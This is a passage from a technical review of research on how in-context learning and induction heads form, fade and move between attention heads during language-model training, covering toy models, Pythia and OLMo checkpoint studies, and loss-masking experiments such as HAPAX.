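The consequences are clearest if every vector is a single number with target 1 and the shared parts have already formed, so that $b = c = 1$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, as in the team's simulations, the loss is:

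| State | $a$ | $d$ | Loss with $\mu = 0.1$ | Loss with $\mu = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither strategy | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Copying only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Copying, hybrid half formed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Copying half gone | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Hybrid only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With $\mu = 0.1$, the loss keeps falling as the network moves from copying to the hybrid strategy. When the network only copies, the slope of the loss is zero for $a$ but $-2\mu = -0.2$ for $d$, so $d$ starts to grow. As it grows, the penalty pushes $a$ down. With $\mu = 0$, copying alone reduces the loss to zero, so the slope for $d$ is also zero and the network stays where it is.

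Copying comes first only if $d$ learns more slowly than $a$. In the simulations, $d$ had 160 entries and the other vectors had 20 each, to reflect the difficulty of learning thousands of pairings. The error for copying fell quickly and later rose again, much as in the transformer. The toy model also showed a brief setback in the hybrid strategy just as copying formed, and a similar setback was then found in the transformer's loss. In a few simulations with other random starts, the vectors never left the initial plateau.

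Under the model, copying should last if it fits the data as well as the hybrid strategy does. In the usual task it fits less well, because it has to match the query with a different drawing of the same character, while the hybrid strategy compares the query with a fixed label. Singh's team therefore made the matching image in the context identical to the query, and copying persisted in both the two-layer network and a 12-layer one like those of 2023.

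Chan's team had found that in-context learning was weakest when all images of a class were identical. That seems to contradict this result, but their dataset had only one image per class, which made memorising easy. Singh's team kept 20 images per class, so memorising was as hard as before, and made only the match within a sequence exact. Exact matches are common in ordinary text because a repeated token has the same embedding each time. This could help simple copying last in language models, but Singh's team did not test it on text.

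The experiments give only limited evidence about whether in-context learning lasts. In the larger network, it fades so slowly that it was still fading in the ordinary run when training stopped, although it showed no sign of decline in the run with identical images. In one two-layer network with MLPs, in-context learning faded and later came back, so a strategy that looks final may not be.

### Weight decay and competition for capacity

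Singh and colleagues proposed in 2023 that copying and memorising compete for room in the residual stream. Wider embeddings provide more room, and copying peaked higher and declined more slowly in models with wider embeddings. To check whether width simply made copying easier, they also trained models on data that allowed only one of the two strategies. In these models, wider embeddings consistently improved memorising but not copying. If width had only sped up memorising, wider models should have abandoned copying sooner. The slower decline therefore supports competition, although the evidence is indirect.

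Penalising large weights had the strongest effect. With moderate L2 regularisation, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, copying did not fade within the training time, and memorising declined instead. The team infer that copying needs smaller weights overall. With a stronger penalty, copying did fade, and the models did not memorise well either. But in Nguyen and Reddy's network, copying fades only with regularisation. A penalty on large weights therefore does not always favour copying, and its effect probably depends on which strategy needs larger weights in a given network.

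The 2023 study also found that weight decay reduced fading when applied to the MLPs or the image encoder, but not when applied only to the attention layers. This suggests that the 12-layer models stored the pairings mostly outside attention. In-context learning also faded in the two-layer network of 2025, which had no MLPs, so fading does not require competition from MLPs.

### Fit against complexity

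Wurgaft and colleagues explain fading without reference to circuits. In their formula, the model switches to memorising when the loss term equals the complexity term, which happens at training step

$$n^* = \left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/p}$$

As before, $\Delta C$ is the complexity penalty on memorising and $\Delta L$ is the advantage in loss from memorising. Because $p$ is below 1, the delay grows faster than the penalty. If $p$ were 0.5, doubling the penalty would quadruple the delay. When the task was to estimate the mix of colours in an urn, the delay grew faster than linearly with the number of urns, as expected. With the most urns, the models switched later than the formula predicted.

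The formula may also explain the experiment with identical images. If an exact match removes the advantage of memorising, $\Delta L$ goes to zero and the switch never happens. In the toy model, $\mu$ plays the same role. Copying therefore fades for the same reason in both accounts, and in the toy model the strategies also share parts.

The two sets of results are harder to reconcile on model size. In Wurgaft's experiments, wider MLPs lowered the complexity penalty and led to more memorising. In the 2023 experiments, wider embeddings made copying last longer. One possible reason is that a wider MLP can store more, while a wider embedding also relieves competition in the residual stream. The formula does not distinguish between the two kinds of width because it has a single penalty for the whole model.

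Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, describe the same kind of switch among four strategies instead of two. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random Markov chains with 10 states. Each strategy counts either single tokens or pairs of tokens, and uses these counts either to estimate the probabilities directly (inference) or to recognise which training chains the sequence resembles (retrieval).

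An example with two states, A and B, shows why the difference matters for new chains. Suppose that A follows A with probability 0.9 in one training chain and 0.1 in the other. A new chain has a probability of 0.6, and in the context A has followed A six times out of ten. Inference from pairs, with one added to each count, gives 7/12, or about 0.58. Retrieval compares how well each training chain explains the context:

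$$\frac{0.9^6 \times 0.1^4}{0.1^6 \times 0.9^4} = 81$$

It therefore gives the first chain 81 times the weight of the second and predicts about 0.89. More context of the same kind shifts even more weight to the wrong chain. On sequences from the training chains, though, retrieval is the better strategy.

With 128 training chains, the model's errors on both familiar and new chains dropped sharply at about step 600, when an induction head formed. The errors on new chains later rose again, while those on familiar chains did not. Park's team attribute this to retrieval overtaking inference from pairs. Gibson's team later found the same sequence of changes for an intermediate number of chains.

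A weighted mixture of the four strategies reproduced the model's predictions almost exactly. This is good evidence about what the model computes, but it does not explain why the mixture weights change during training. Wurgaft's formula is meant to explain that change, but it covers only two strategies, which the researchers have to specify in advance.

### Fading as underfitting

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue that the generalising solution is an unfinished version of the memorising one, so there need not be two competing circuits. They study the regression task of Raventós and colleagues, in which each sequence gives examples of one linear function from a fixed training set.

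The main model is kernel regression, which learns how to weight a fixed set of features and cannot develop new ones. With more data, it fits the memorising solution term by term, starting with the simplest polynomials. It first predicts with the average training function. Next it learns a degree-three term, which averages the products of each example's input and output, then multiplies that average by the new input. With one variable and the examples (1, 2) and (−1, −2), the average product is 2, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 6. This works for any linear function, including ones absent from training. Only higher-degree terms pull the estimate towards the nearest training function, and when the model learns them, its error on new functions rises.

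These higher terms depend on how far the set of training functions departs from a Gaussian distribution, which is fully described by its average and covariance. A large random sample from a Gaussian departs from it very little. Turnbull and Simon conclude that the number of tasks matters mainly because having more tasks makes the set more Gaussian. In one test, they trained a network with fixed features on only four functions, chosen to have the right average and covariance. The network generalised almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise after a billion samples.

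They also tested the idea in 12-layer transformers, which can develop new features, and kept the number of functions at 256. A transformer trained on an ordinary random set first generalised and then memorised. When they removed the set's kurtosis, its fourth-order departure from a Gaussian, the transformer kept generalising to the end of the run. When they removed only part of it, the transformer memorised later than usual. This is strong evidence for regression, because the experiment changed kurtosis, the proposed cause, without changing the number of tasks.

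The argument is harder to extend to few-shot labels. If copying were an unfinished form of the hybrid strategy, a network should have to learn copying first. But in Singh's two-layer network, the hybrid strategy formed on nearly the same schedule when copying was blocked. Turnbull and Simon restrict their proof to linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Their result still shows that a rise and fall of in-context ability is not enough evidence that an induction circuit, or any other circuit, has formed and been replaced.

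If memorising adds to the generalising solution instead of erasing it, some of the lost ability should be recoverable. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested this in a three-block transformer that had learned regression from context and then memorised its training functions. They used Fisher information, which measures how much the model's output changes when the weights move in a given direction. It is higher for directions that matter for many examples than for those that matter for only a few.

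Keeping only the high directions in the second block's MLP made the model better on new functions and worse on the training functions. This recovered about half of the generalisation lost since the best earlier checkpoint. The same operation on the second block's attention layer only hurt performance. The result fits the underfitting account, but it fits competition as well, since weight decay on the MLPs also protected copying in the 2023 experiments.

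### Tokens the model does not know

*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) separates conditional from structural in-context learning, which other studies combine. Conditional in-context learning may depend on what the model knows about each token. Structural in-context learning still works when the researchers replace a token's embedding with a random vector, so that only the structure of the sentence can help.

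They tested this on public checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of language models that learn to fill in missing words. For each checkpoint, they trained a small classifier to tell nouns from adjectives using the model's internal representations, then applied it to sentences of the form "The … is …" with random vectors in the gaps. Accuracy rose early in MultiBERT's training and then fell to chance. On sentences with the words swapped, such as "The happy is dog", the models came to rely more on the word and less on its position. The benefit of context faded faster for common words than for rare ones. Structural learning also faded in Pythia-1.4B, a language model that predicts the next token.

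L2 regularisation did not preserve structural in-context learning in a synthetic version of the task. Resetting all token embeddings every 1,000 steps did preserve it, because the model could never rely on them, but this also prevented the model from memorising anything in the embeddings. When the embeddings were reset only during an early part of training, the model used stored knowledge for common tokens and context for rare or new ones. GPT-2 also became much better at simple logical inferences about unknown tokens after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning in which about 10% of the tokens were replaced by random vectors and the original embeddings were restored after each step.

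This evidence comes from real language models, but it does not show that their induction heads fade. The usual test for those heads uses repeated random tokens, which still have trained embeddings. As training shapes the embeddings, a random vector becomes less and less like anything the model sees, so the model may fail on it even if it can still copy familiar tokens. The success of the resets is consistent with this explanation, because they regularly expose the model to unfamiliar embeddings during training.

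### Fading in the opposite direction

In-context learning does not always come first. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, trained four-layer transformers on two tasks, labeling handwritten characters and predicting points on a sine wave from ten examples. They varied how fast the right answers changed during training and how reliable the examples in the context were.

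On the characters, with fixed labels, the models first used the context and gradually shifted to relying on their weights. On the sine waves, when the target wave changed moderately from step to step, they first relied on their weights and used the context only later.

Ku's team explain the order in which models adopt the strategies by how hard each one is to learn. They trained models on data that strongly favoured one strategy and added up the loss over the whole run. For the characters, the total loss was lower for using context, which needs only a match between images, while memorising means learning 1,623 classes. For the sine waves, it was lower for using weights, since one wave is easy to store but inferring a new one from examples is hard. In both tasks, the models first adopted the strategy with the lower total loss.

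To test the explanation, the team made memorising easier by reducing the number of characters to 100. The models then relied first on their weights and later on the context, the reverse of the usual order. Since the task was otherwise the same, this supports the link between how hard a strategy is to learn and when it appears. The result also shows that the final strategy depends on the data. Each label had a 0.05% chance of flipping at every step, so it changed about 25 times over the 50,000 steps. Stored labels therefore kept going out of date, while 95% of the labels in the context were right.

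When labels never changed and the context was always right, the models still strongly preferred the context at the end of training. Ku's team suggest that using context may have almost no lasting disadvantage for a transformer and that memorising may be too hard to learn. The runs may also have been too short for the preference to fade. They covered 6.4 million sequences, whereas in Singh's two-layer network the hybrid strategy took over only after about 20 million. The learning rates and networks differ, so these figures are not directly comparable, but a longer run could show whether the preference lasts.

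## How the set of induction heads changes in language models

In the few-shot tasks, the in-context strategy itself fades, which is called transience. In turnover, the model keeps an ability but different heads come to perform it. To tell the two apart, researchers need to measure the whole model's performance and test every head at each checkpoint. Tracing only the final model's heads backwards would miss any that passed the test earlier in training but later stopped.

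### The same function in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. In one task, the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Induction heads and other heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, and name-mover heads use this information to attend to "Mary" and copy it.

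The heads that performed these tasks changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 (layer 4, head 6) began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 continued series such as "11, 12" but lost this function near the end of training, just as head 11.0 gained it. The model's performance on the tasks hardly fell.

The steps of the name-moving circuit also stayed the same. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads that performed each function and measured how much of the effect on the answer those heads accounted for. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. This is good evidence that the method persists while the heads change, although other mechanisms may also contribute. They suggest that other heads compensate when one stops performing its function, but they did not test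 this, and their clearest examples are not induction heads.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) gives a similar example from experiments that remove heads. Head 7.4 contributes to a task early in training, head 7.5 is prominent at step 3,000, and head 7.2 still helps at the end. By step 32,000, removing either 7.4 or 7.5 improves the result.

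### Induction heads in three larger models

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) looks for turnover among induction heads in three models. Pythia 1B has 128 heads and was trained on 300 billion tokens. OLMo 1B has 256 heads and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. OLMoE also has 256 heads and was trained on 5.1 trillion tokens, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights for each token. Xu describes ten checkpoints per model but lists only nine for OLMo and eight for OLMoE.

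The test uses 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. Each sequence contains the pair A B once and ends with another A. Selectivity is a head's attention from the final A to B, divided by a baseline for attention to other positions. A head counts as an induction head if its selectivity is at least 50.

The baseline in the published formula is attention spread evenly over the other 255 tokens, so a selectivity of 50 means that B gets about 20% of the attention. This formula cannot give a value above 255, but Xu reports a selectivity of 585 for a head that attends to the first token. Xu therefore probably used the head's measured attention to other positions as the baseline. If so, selectivity can rise because a head attends less elsewhere, and it cannot be converted directly into a prefix-matching score.

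Induction heads appeared early in all three models. Pythia's head 4.4 had a selectivity of 4 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at 6.3 billion. In a separate measurement at about 2.1 billion tokens, a head had already reached 125. The first strong head therefore formed between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, at about the time of the phase change in Olsson's small models.

The other two models have no public checkpoints early enough to show when their induction heads formed. OLMo's first checkpoint is at 2 billion tokens, and according to one of the paper's tables, one of its final induction heads already passes the test there, but elsewhere the paper puts the first head at about 10 billion tokens. OLMoE already had at least five induction heads at its first checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens.

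### Two thirds of the final heads, one third overlap

Xu compared the heads that passed at the first checkpoint with any induction heads to those that passed at the end. The overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The reported overlaps and set sizes imply these counts:

| Model | First set found at | Kept to the end | Dropped out | Joined later | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
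| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion tokens | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 20 billion tokens | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

Xu also reports that at least two thirds of the final heads are present after only 0.3% to 2% of training. Both results can be true because the second one ignores heads that later drop out. With $E$ for the early set and $F$ for the final set,

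$$\text{share of final heads found} = \frac{|E \cap F|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{|E \cap F|}{|E \cup F|}$$

At 6 billion tokens, Pythia has two of its three final induction heads, a share of two thirds. It also has three induction heads that later drop out, which lowers the overlap to one third. Someone who studied only this checkpoint would find most of the final heads, but three of the five heads they found would be temporary.

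The results for OLMo and OLMoE also come from different checkpoints. OLMo had one of its three final heads at 2 billion tokens and two at 10 billion, so its overlap had already reached two thirds by then. OLMoE reached two thirds at 41 billion tokens, one checkpoint after the set in the table. Heads were replaced only in Pythia and OLMoE, while OLMo gained heads without losing any.

Some of the heads that dropped out were among the strongest. In OLMoE, head 7.15 fell from a selectivity of 165 to 3, and head 6.1 fell from 156 to 1. In Pythia, heads 5.7 and 4.4 started with almost the same selectivity, but 5.7 fell to about the cutoff while 4.4 ended at 182. Pythia's head 7.0 was absent from the first set and reached 113. The overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu moved the cutoff between 30 and 100, so the turnover does not depend on the choice of 50.

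### Heads that still matter after they drop out

A head can stop attending like an induction head and still help the model with induction. To check, Xu removed groups of heads and measured the change in accuracy on the same test. The results are in percentage points:

| Heads removed | Where they attend at the end | Effect early in training | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia's dropped heads | First token | −10.2 | +0.3 |
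| Pythia's final induction heads | Token after the earlier copy | – | −3.8 |
| OLMoE's dropped heads | Mixed | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE's head 6.1 alone | Earlier copy of the current token | – | −3.1 |
| OLMoE's head 10.2 alone | First token | – | −0.3 |

The heads that came to attend to the first token had stopped contributing to induction. An induction head already attends there when it finds no match, so this change may require little more than the head no longer finding matches. OLMoE's heads 7.15 and 6.1 instead came to attend from the second A to the first A, and removing 6.1 still did clear damage.

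Another OLMoE head, 3.15, attended to earlier copies throughout training but never met the test for an induction head. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with an average of 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. Such a head can support induction by passing on the position of the earlier copy, as in GPT-2's second mechanism, but the experiment does not show whether OLMoE uses that mechanism. Only OLMoE had heads that changed in this way.

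The results do not fully support Xu's conclusion that the model's induction ability is stable while its heads change. Removing Pythia's dropped heads early in training lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, so accuracy must have been at least 10.2% then, but it was only 4.05% at the end of training. OLMoE's accuracy also fell, from at least 10.3% to 4.8%. The models may have lost part of the ability the test measures, or they may have learned that a single repetition of a random pair is weak evidence about what comes next.

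Low accuracy also makes the effects of removing heads hard to measure. In a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), removing 11 randomly chosen heads from Pythia 1B raised its accuracy from 4% to 36%. Eight other random choices gave accuracies between 0.65% and 28%. Xu therefore compared the final results in the table with four to eight random removals instead of one.

### Attention to the first token

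Many heads in trained language models attend mostly to the first token, regardless of the text. In Xu's three models, the number of such heads grew from 7 to 63, from 11 to 202 and from 4 to 176, and no head stopped attending this way. Turnover therefore does not affect every kind of head.

Attention mainly to the first token became widespread much later than induction in the two models that Xu describes as trained on DCLM, a web-text dataset. OLMo had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but it took until 264 billion, about 11 times as many, for half of its heads to attend mainly to the first token. OLMoE reached these points at 20 and 419 billion tokens, a factor of 21.

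The gap between the formation of induction heads and the spread of attention to the first token depends on the milestone. In OLMoE, 10% of heads attended to the first token at 41 billion tokens, only twice as many tokens as its first induction heads took to form. Pythia reached 10% at the same checkpoint as its induction heads, but took about 50 times as long to reach half. Induction heads therefore form well before most heads attend to the first token in all three models, but Pythia's checkpoints do not show a clear gap between the beginnings of the two changes.

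The change was also more abrupt in OLMo, where the share of heads that attend mainly to the first token jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints. In OLMoE, the share rose gradually. Xu attributes this difference to architecture, on the grounds that both models trained on the same data. But OLMo's developer, Ai2, says in its *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* that the model trained on an improved version of a different dataset, Dolma, so the data may also explain part of the difference.

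### From induction to function vectors

Some induction heads take on another function. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a few-shot prompt demonstrates, such as naming a country's capital. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The head's function-vector score measures how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

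*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* measured induction scores and function-vector scores at eight checkpoints in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that ended with high function-vector scores had started with induction scores as high as those of the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then gradually fell while their function-vector scores rose. The paper found no head that changed in the opposite direction, partly because function-vector heads hardly exist when induction heads form.

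Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations for why a head's induction score falls as it becomes a function-vector head. Induction may be an early stage that the head leaves behind once it learns the more useful function-vector behaviour. Alternatively, the head may do both jobs, so its induction score falls only because its attention is divided. The first explanation does not account for function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second does not easily explain why removing function-vector heads with little induction behaviour still harms few-shot performance. They lean towards the first and suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

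This finding limits what Xu's test can show about dropped heads. The test has no category for function-vector heads, and the removal experiments measured only induction on random tokens. A head that no longer matters for that task may still be useful on ordinary text.

### Cutoffs, checkpoints and random seeds

The number of heads that can drop out depends on the cutoff for counting a head. In Xu's companion paper, cutoffs of 50, 30 and 10 select three, six and eleven heads in the final Pythia 1B. Removing these sets eliminates 94%, 99% and 100% of the model's accuracy on the induction test. The strictest cutoff therefore misses little that matters for this test. However, 33 of the 128 heads have more induction selectivity than Xu's estimate of the noise level, so the scores form a continuum here too.

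When a cutoff determines which heads count, small changes in heads' scores can look like turnover. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) found an overlap of only 0.2 between a final model's heads for specific answers and those at the checkpoint just before it. The paper interprets this as frequent changes of role, but heads close to the cutoff could produce a similar result. Small changes in score cannot explain the largest changes in OLMoE, where selectivity fell from over 150 to 3 or less.

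The spacing of the checkpoints is a greater limitation. After 1.1 billion tokens, Xu's main comparison includes only four checkpoints of Pythia 1B, at about 6, 21, 80 and 300 billion tokens. A head could drop out and return between two of them. The gaps also make it hard to tell whether a new head takes over because an old one has faded, or the old one fades because it is no longer needed. Tigges's team used all 154 public checkpoints of the 160-million-parameter model, so they could date such changes much more precisely.

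The set of induction heads can stay exactly the same over short periods of training. In the companion paper, a 124-million-parameter model switched from one collection of English web text to another, and the same five heads passed the test before and after about half a billion more tokens. The result might have been different with much longer training or a switch to very different text.

Each of Xu's three large models also comes from a single training run. Which heads drop out probably depends on chance, because even the final heads differ between runs. In the companion paper, six copies of a 51-million-parameter model learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. The analysis picked out heads in the first layer in one copy and in the last three layers in the other five.

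Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared heads on a larger scale in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, training up to 50 copies of each of 26 model designs. They matched every head with the most similar one in the same layer of each other copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to 1 in the first layer but only about 0.7 in the fifth. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay, made heads more alike across copies in deeper models. The study covers only finished models and does not single out induction heads, so it does not show whether the turnover of induction heads during training varies between runs.

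To study turnover among induction heads, researchers need many training runs with many checkpoints. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released nine new runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, in addition to the original runs. They note that the models begin to give non-random answers near step 1,000, about when induction heads reportedly form, but the only evidence for a link is the timing.

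In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) used these runs to study heads that attend to the previous token, the other half of the induction circuit. These heads emerged at around step 1,000 in every run, somewhat earlier and more steeply in larger models, but their layers varied more. Trott tracked the highest score in each model at each checkpoint, which would look the same if one previous-token head replaced another. Applying Xu's test to every head in these runs would show whether an overlap of one third is typical and how much the overlap varies by chance, at least for models of up to 410 million parameters.

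## Training that rewards copying less or more

Tracking heads across checkpoints shows what forms and when, but not whether one ability must form before another. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training, which would test whether function-vector heads need induction heads to form first. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, changing the loss so that copying repeated text no longer reduced it.

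### The masking rule

They call the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads every token as usual, but a token doesn't count towards the loss if it completes a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the context. With $\mathcal{U}$ for the positions that count, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{U}} \ln p(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}), \qquad \mathcal{U} = \{\, j : (x_{j-1}, x_j) \ne (x_{i-1}, x_i) \text{ for all } i < j \,\}$$

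In "Mrs Dursley sneezed and Mrs Dursley met Mrs Potter", the rule masks only the second "Dursley". It keeps the second "Mrs" because "and Mrs" is a new pair, and "Potter" because "Mrs Potter" is new.

The rule therefore penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it. If the current token has occurred before, the next token counts toward the loss only if it differs from every token that followed the earlier occurrences. Copying one of those tokens is then always wrong, so training pushes the model away from copying. For example, an induction head would raise the loss by predicting "Dursley" where the correct token is "Potter".

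The team trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model from the same random start. Each had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 41.7 billion tokens of The Pile, with the same settings as the Pythia models. The rule masked the 13.2 billion tokens (31.7%) that complete a pair the model has already seen. Their large share helps to explain why the phase change is visible in the average loss.

At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. To check that this was not just an effect of having fewer tokens to learn from, the team trained a third model for 5,000 steps and masked the same number of positions at random:

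| Model at step 5,000 | Accuracy on repeated random tokens | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random masking | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The effect therefore depends on which positions the rule selects. The HAPAX model is also much worse at predicting ordinary text, by 1.09 nats per token. If this whole difference fell on the masked 31.7% of tokens, the model's loss on those tokens would be about 3.4 nats higher on average.

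In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8. Their scores rose sharply early in training and later declined. Only one head in the HAPAX model passed 0.8, and it developed gradually over 1,800 steps. In two more pairs of runs with other random seeds, 8 and 9 heads passed 0.8 in the ordinary models, compared with 1 and 2 in the HAPAX models.

Many of the remaining prefix-matching heads in the HAPAX model do not copy. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the correct token, so they are not induction heads. In the ordinary model, two of the top ten lowered it.

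### The jump in the in-context learning score

In the ordinary models with the two other seeds, the in-context learning score peaked at 0.45 nats at step 1,600 and then stayed near 0.42. In the HAPAX models, the score stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then turned negative, probably because repeated pairs become more common later in a text and these models have learned to avoid them.

Şahin and colleagues then calculated the score only on texts where copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On these, the ordinary model's score no longer jumped and was statistically indistinguishable from the HAPAX model's. This strengthens one inference from the original coincidence, that the jump in the score and the bump in the loss mainly reflect the model learning to copy repeated text.

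The restricted test is biased, however, because copying is always wrong on the selected tokens. New induction heads can only make the model's predictions there worse, which could hide a simultaneous improvement in other uses of context.

### Abilities that need more than copying

Olsson's team also argued that induction heads might be the basis of in-context learning more broadly. To test this, Şahin and colleagues used 34 few-shot tasks whose answers do not have to appear in the prompt. For example, a model that has seen "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should continue with "Cairo". They ran every task with ordinary prompts and with prompts in which none of the five examples had the same answer as the question.

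| Tasks | Ordinary prompts: ordinary model | Ordinary prompts: HAPAX | Answer withheld: ordinary model | Answer withheld: HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Translating words (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Rules about letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
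| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The two models did about equally well overall on ordinary prompts. With the answer withheld, the HAPAX model did better on 26 of the 28 tasks that showed a significant difference. This second comparison overstates the HAPAX model's ability. If every example in a prompt has the label "positive" and the right answer is "negative", a model that avoids repeating labels has an advantage even if it doesn't understand the task. The first two rows are better evidence, because withholding the answer hardly changes their scores. They show that the HAPAX model can inflect and translate words at least as well as the ordinary model.

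The timing is the strongest evidence against the idea that the phase change must come before broader in-context abilities. In the runs with other seeds, the ordinary model's in-context learning score peaked after about 3.4 billion tokens, while its accuracy with withheld answers stayed below 3% until about 6.3 billion tokens and then rose. That order is consistent with the idea, but the HAPAX model's accuracy rose at about the same time without any phase change. The case for a required order is therefore much weaker than it was in 2022.

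Function-vector heads also developed in the HAPAX model, and removing them still harmed its performance on these tasks. This partly answers Yin and Steinhardt's question, since function-vector heads don't seem to need a sudden, strong induction stage, even if some of them start as induction heads in ordinary training.

The HAPAX model kept some ability to copy and one strong prefix-matching head, so the experiment doesn't show that these abilities can develop with no induction at all. A weak circuit may be enough for them to develop. The team also trained a stricter version, which treated tokens with similar embeddings as repeats, such as "National" with and without a leading space. It masked 52.5% of the tokens and cut repetition accuracy by 89%. Its average on the 34 tasks with ordinary prompts was only 10.9%. Either the abilities depend partly on copying or the model had too little left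 to learn from. A control with random masking at the same rate could help separate these explanations, but the team ran that control only for the milder rule.

Two models with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 52.4 billion tokens, gave similar results. On ordinary prompts, the ordinary model scored 23.0% and the HAPAX model scored 25.2%. These models are still small, and their accuracy on many tasks is low. The experiments can't show whether the abilities of much larger models, such as reasoning over long prompts, would also develop without a phase change.

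### Why some prefix matching survives

Some heads in the HAPAX model still match prefixes, which is surprising because training penalises copying. Şahin and colleagues suspected that previous-token heads form for other reasons, such as putting split words back together, and that some later heads already tend to use their output.

They tested this by combining two checkpoints of the ordinary model. At step 5,000, layer 4 contained a strong previous-token head, but no head in that layer or any earlier one matched prefixes strongly. They inserted this layer's output into the same model at its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, although the later layers were untrained. The three heads that then scored highest were also among the five strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of ordinary training. Two of the HAPAX model's three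 strongest heads also scored higher in this test.

The random starting weights thus seem to favour certain heads, as the lottery-ticket explanation predicts. The effect is small, since a score of 0.122 is far from the 0.8 that a trained head can reach. This bias can help explain which heads match prefixes in the HAPAX model, but not how one of them became so strong.

The team had first tried to prevent induction by other means, and the failures are informative:

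- Penalising prefix-matching attention on synthetic repeated sequences left copying in natural text intact.
- Penalising it on the training text lowered the scores, but the model learned to copy by attending one position away from the usual target.
- Resetting the weights of every head that scored above 0.3 produced about three times as many induction heads in a model with 160 million parameters.

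The model learns some way to copy as long as copying reduces the loss. The second failure also shows that a model with a low prefix-matching score may still be able to copy.

### More weight on repeated text

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) both reduced and increased the reward for copying. They used the two-layer model with 3 million parameters from Hoogland's study of training stages. They used the susceptibility pattern that separates the induction circuit from the other heads to find the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, such as the second and later appearances of a rare biological term. They then multiplied the loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each weighting.

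A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form sooner and reach higher prefix-matching scores. The unchanged models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token head scores changed similarly. This graded response is strong evidence that the reward for predicting repeated text controls how soon and how strongly the circuit forms in this model. The experiment did not test few-shot abilities, so it cannot show what else a model gains from forming the circuit sooner.

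### Practice at copying

If induction heads were the bottleneck for in-context learning, training with more copying should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, using models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They inserted snippets into the training text, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. In a second version the repeat was in reverse order, and a third version mixed the two. The chance of inserting a snippet before each natural text started at 50% and fell steadily to zero by the end of training. Every model of a given size had the same number of updates, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

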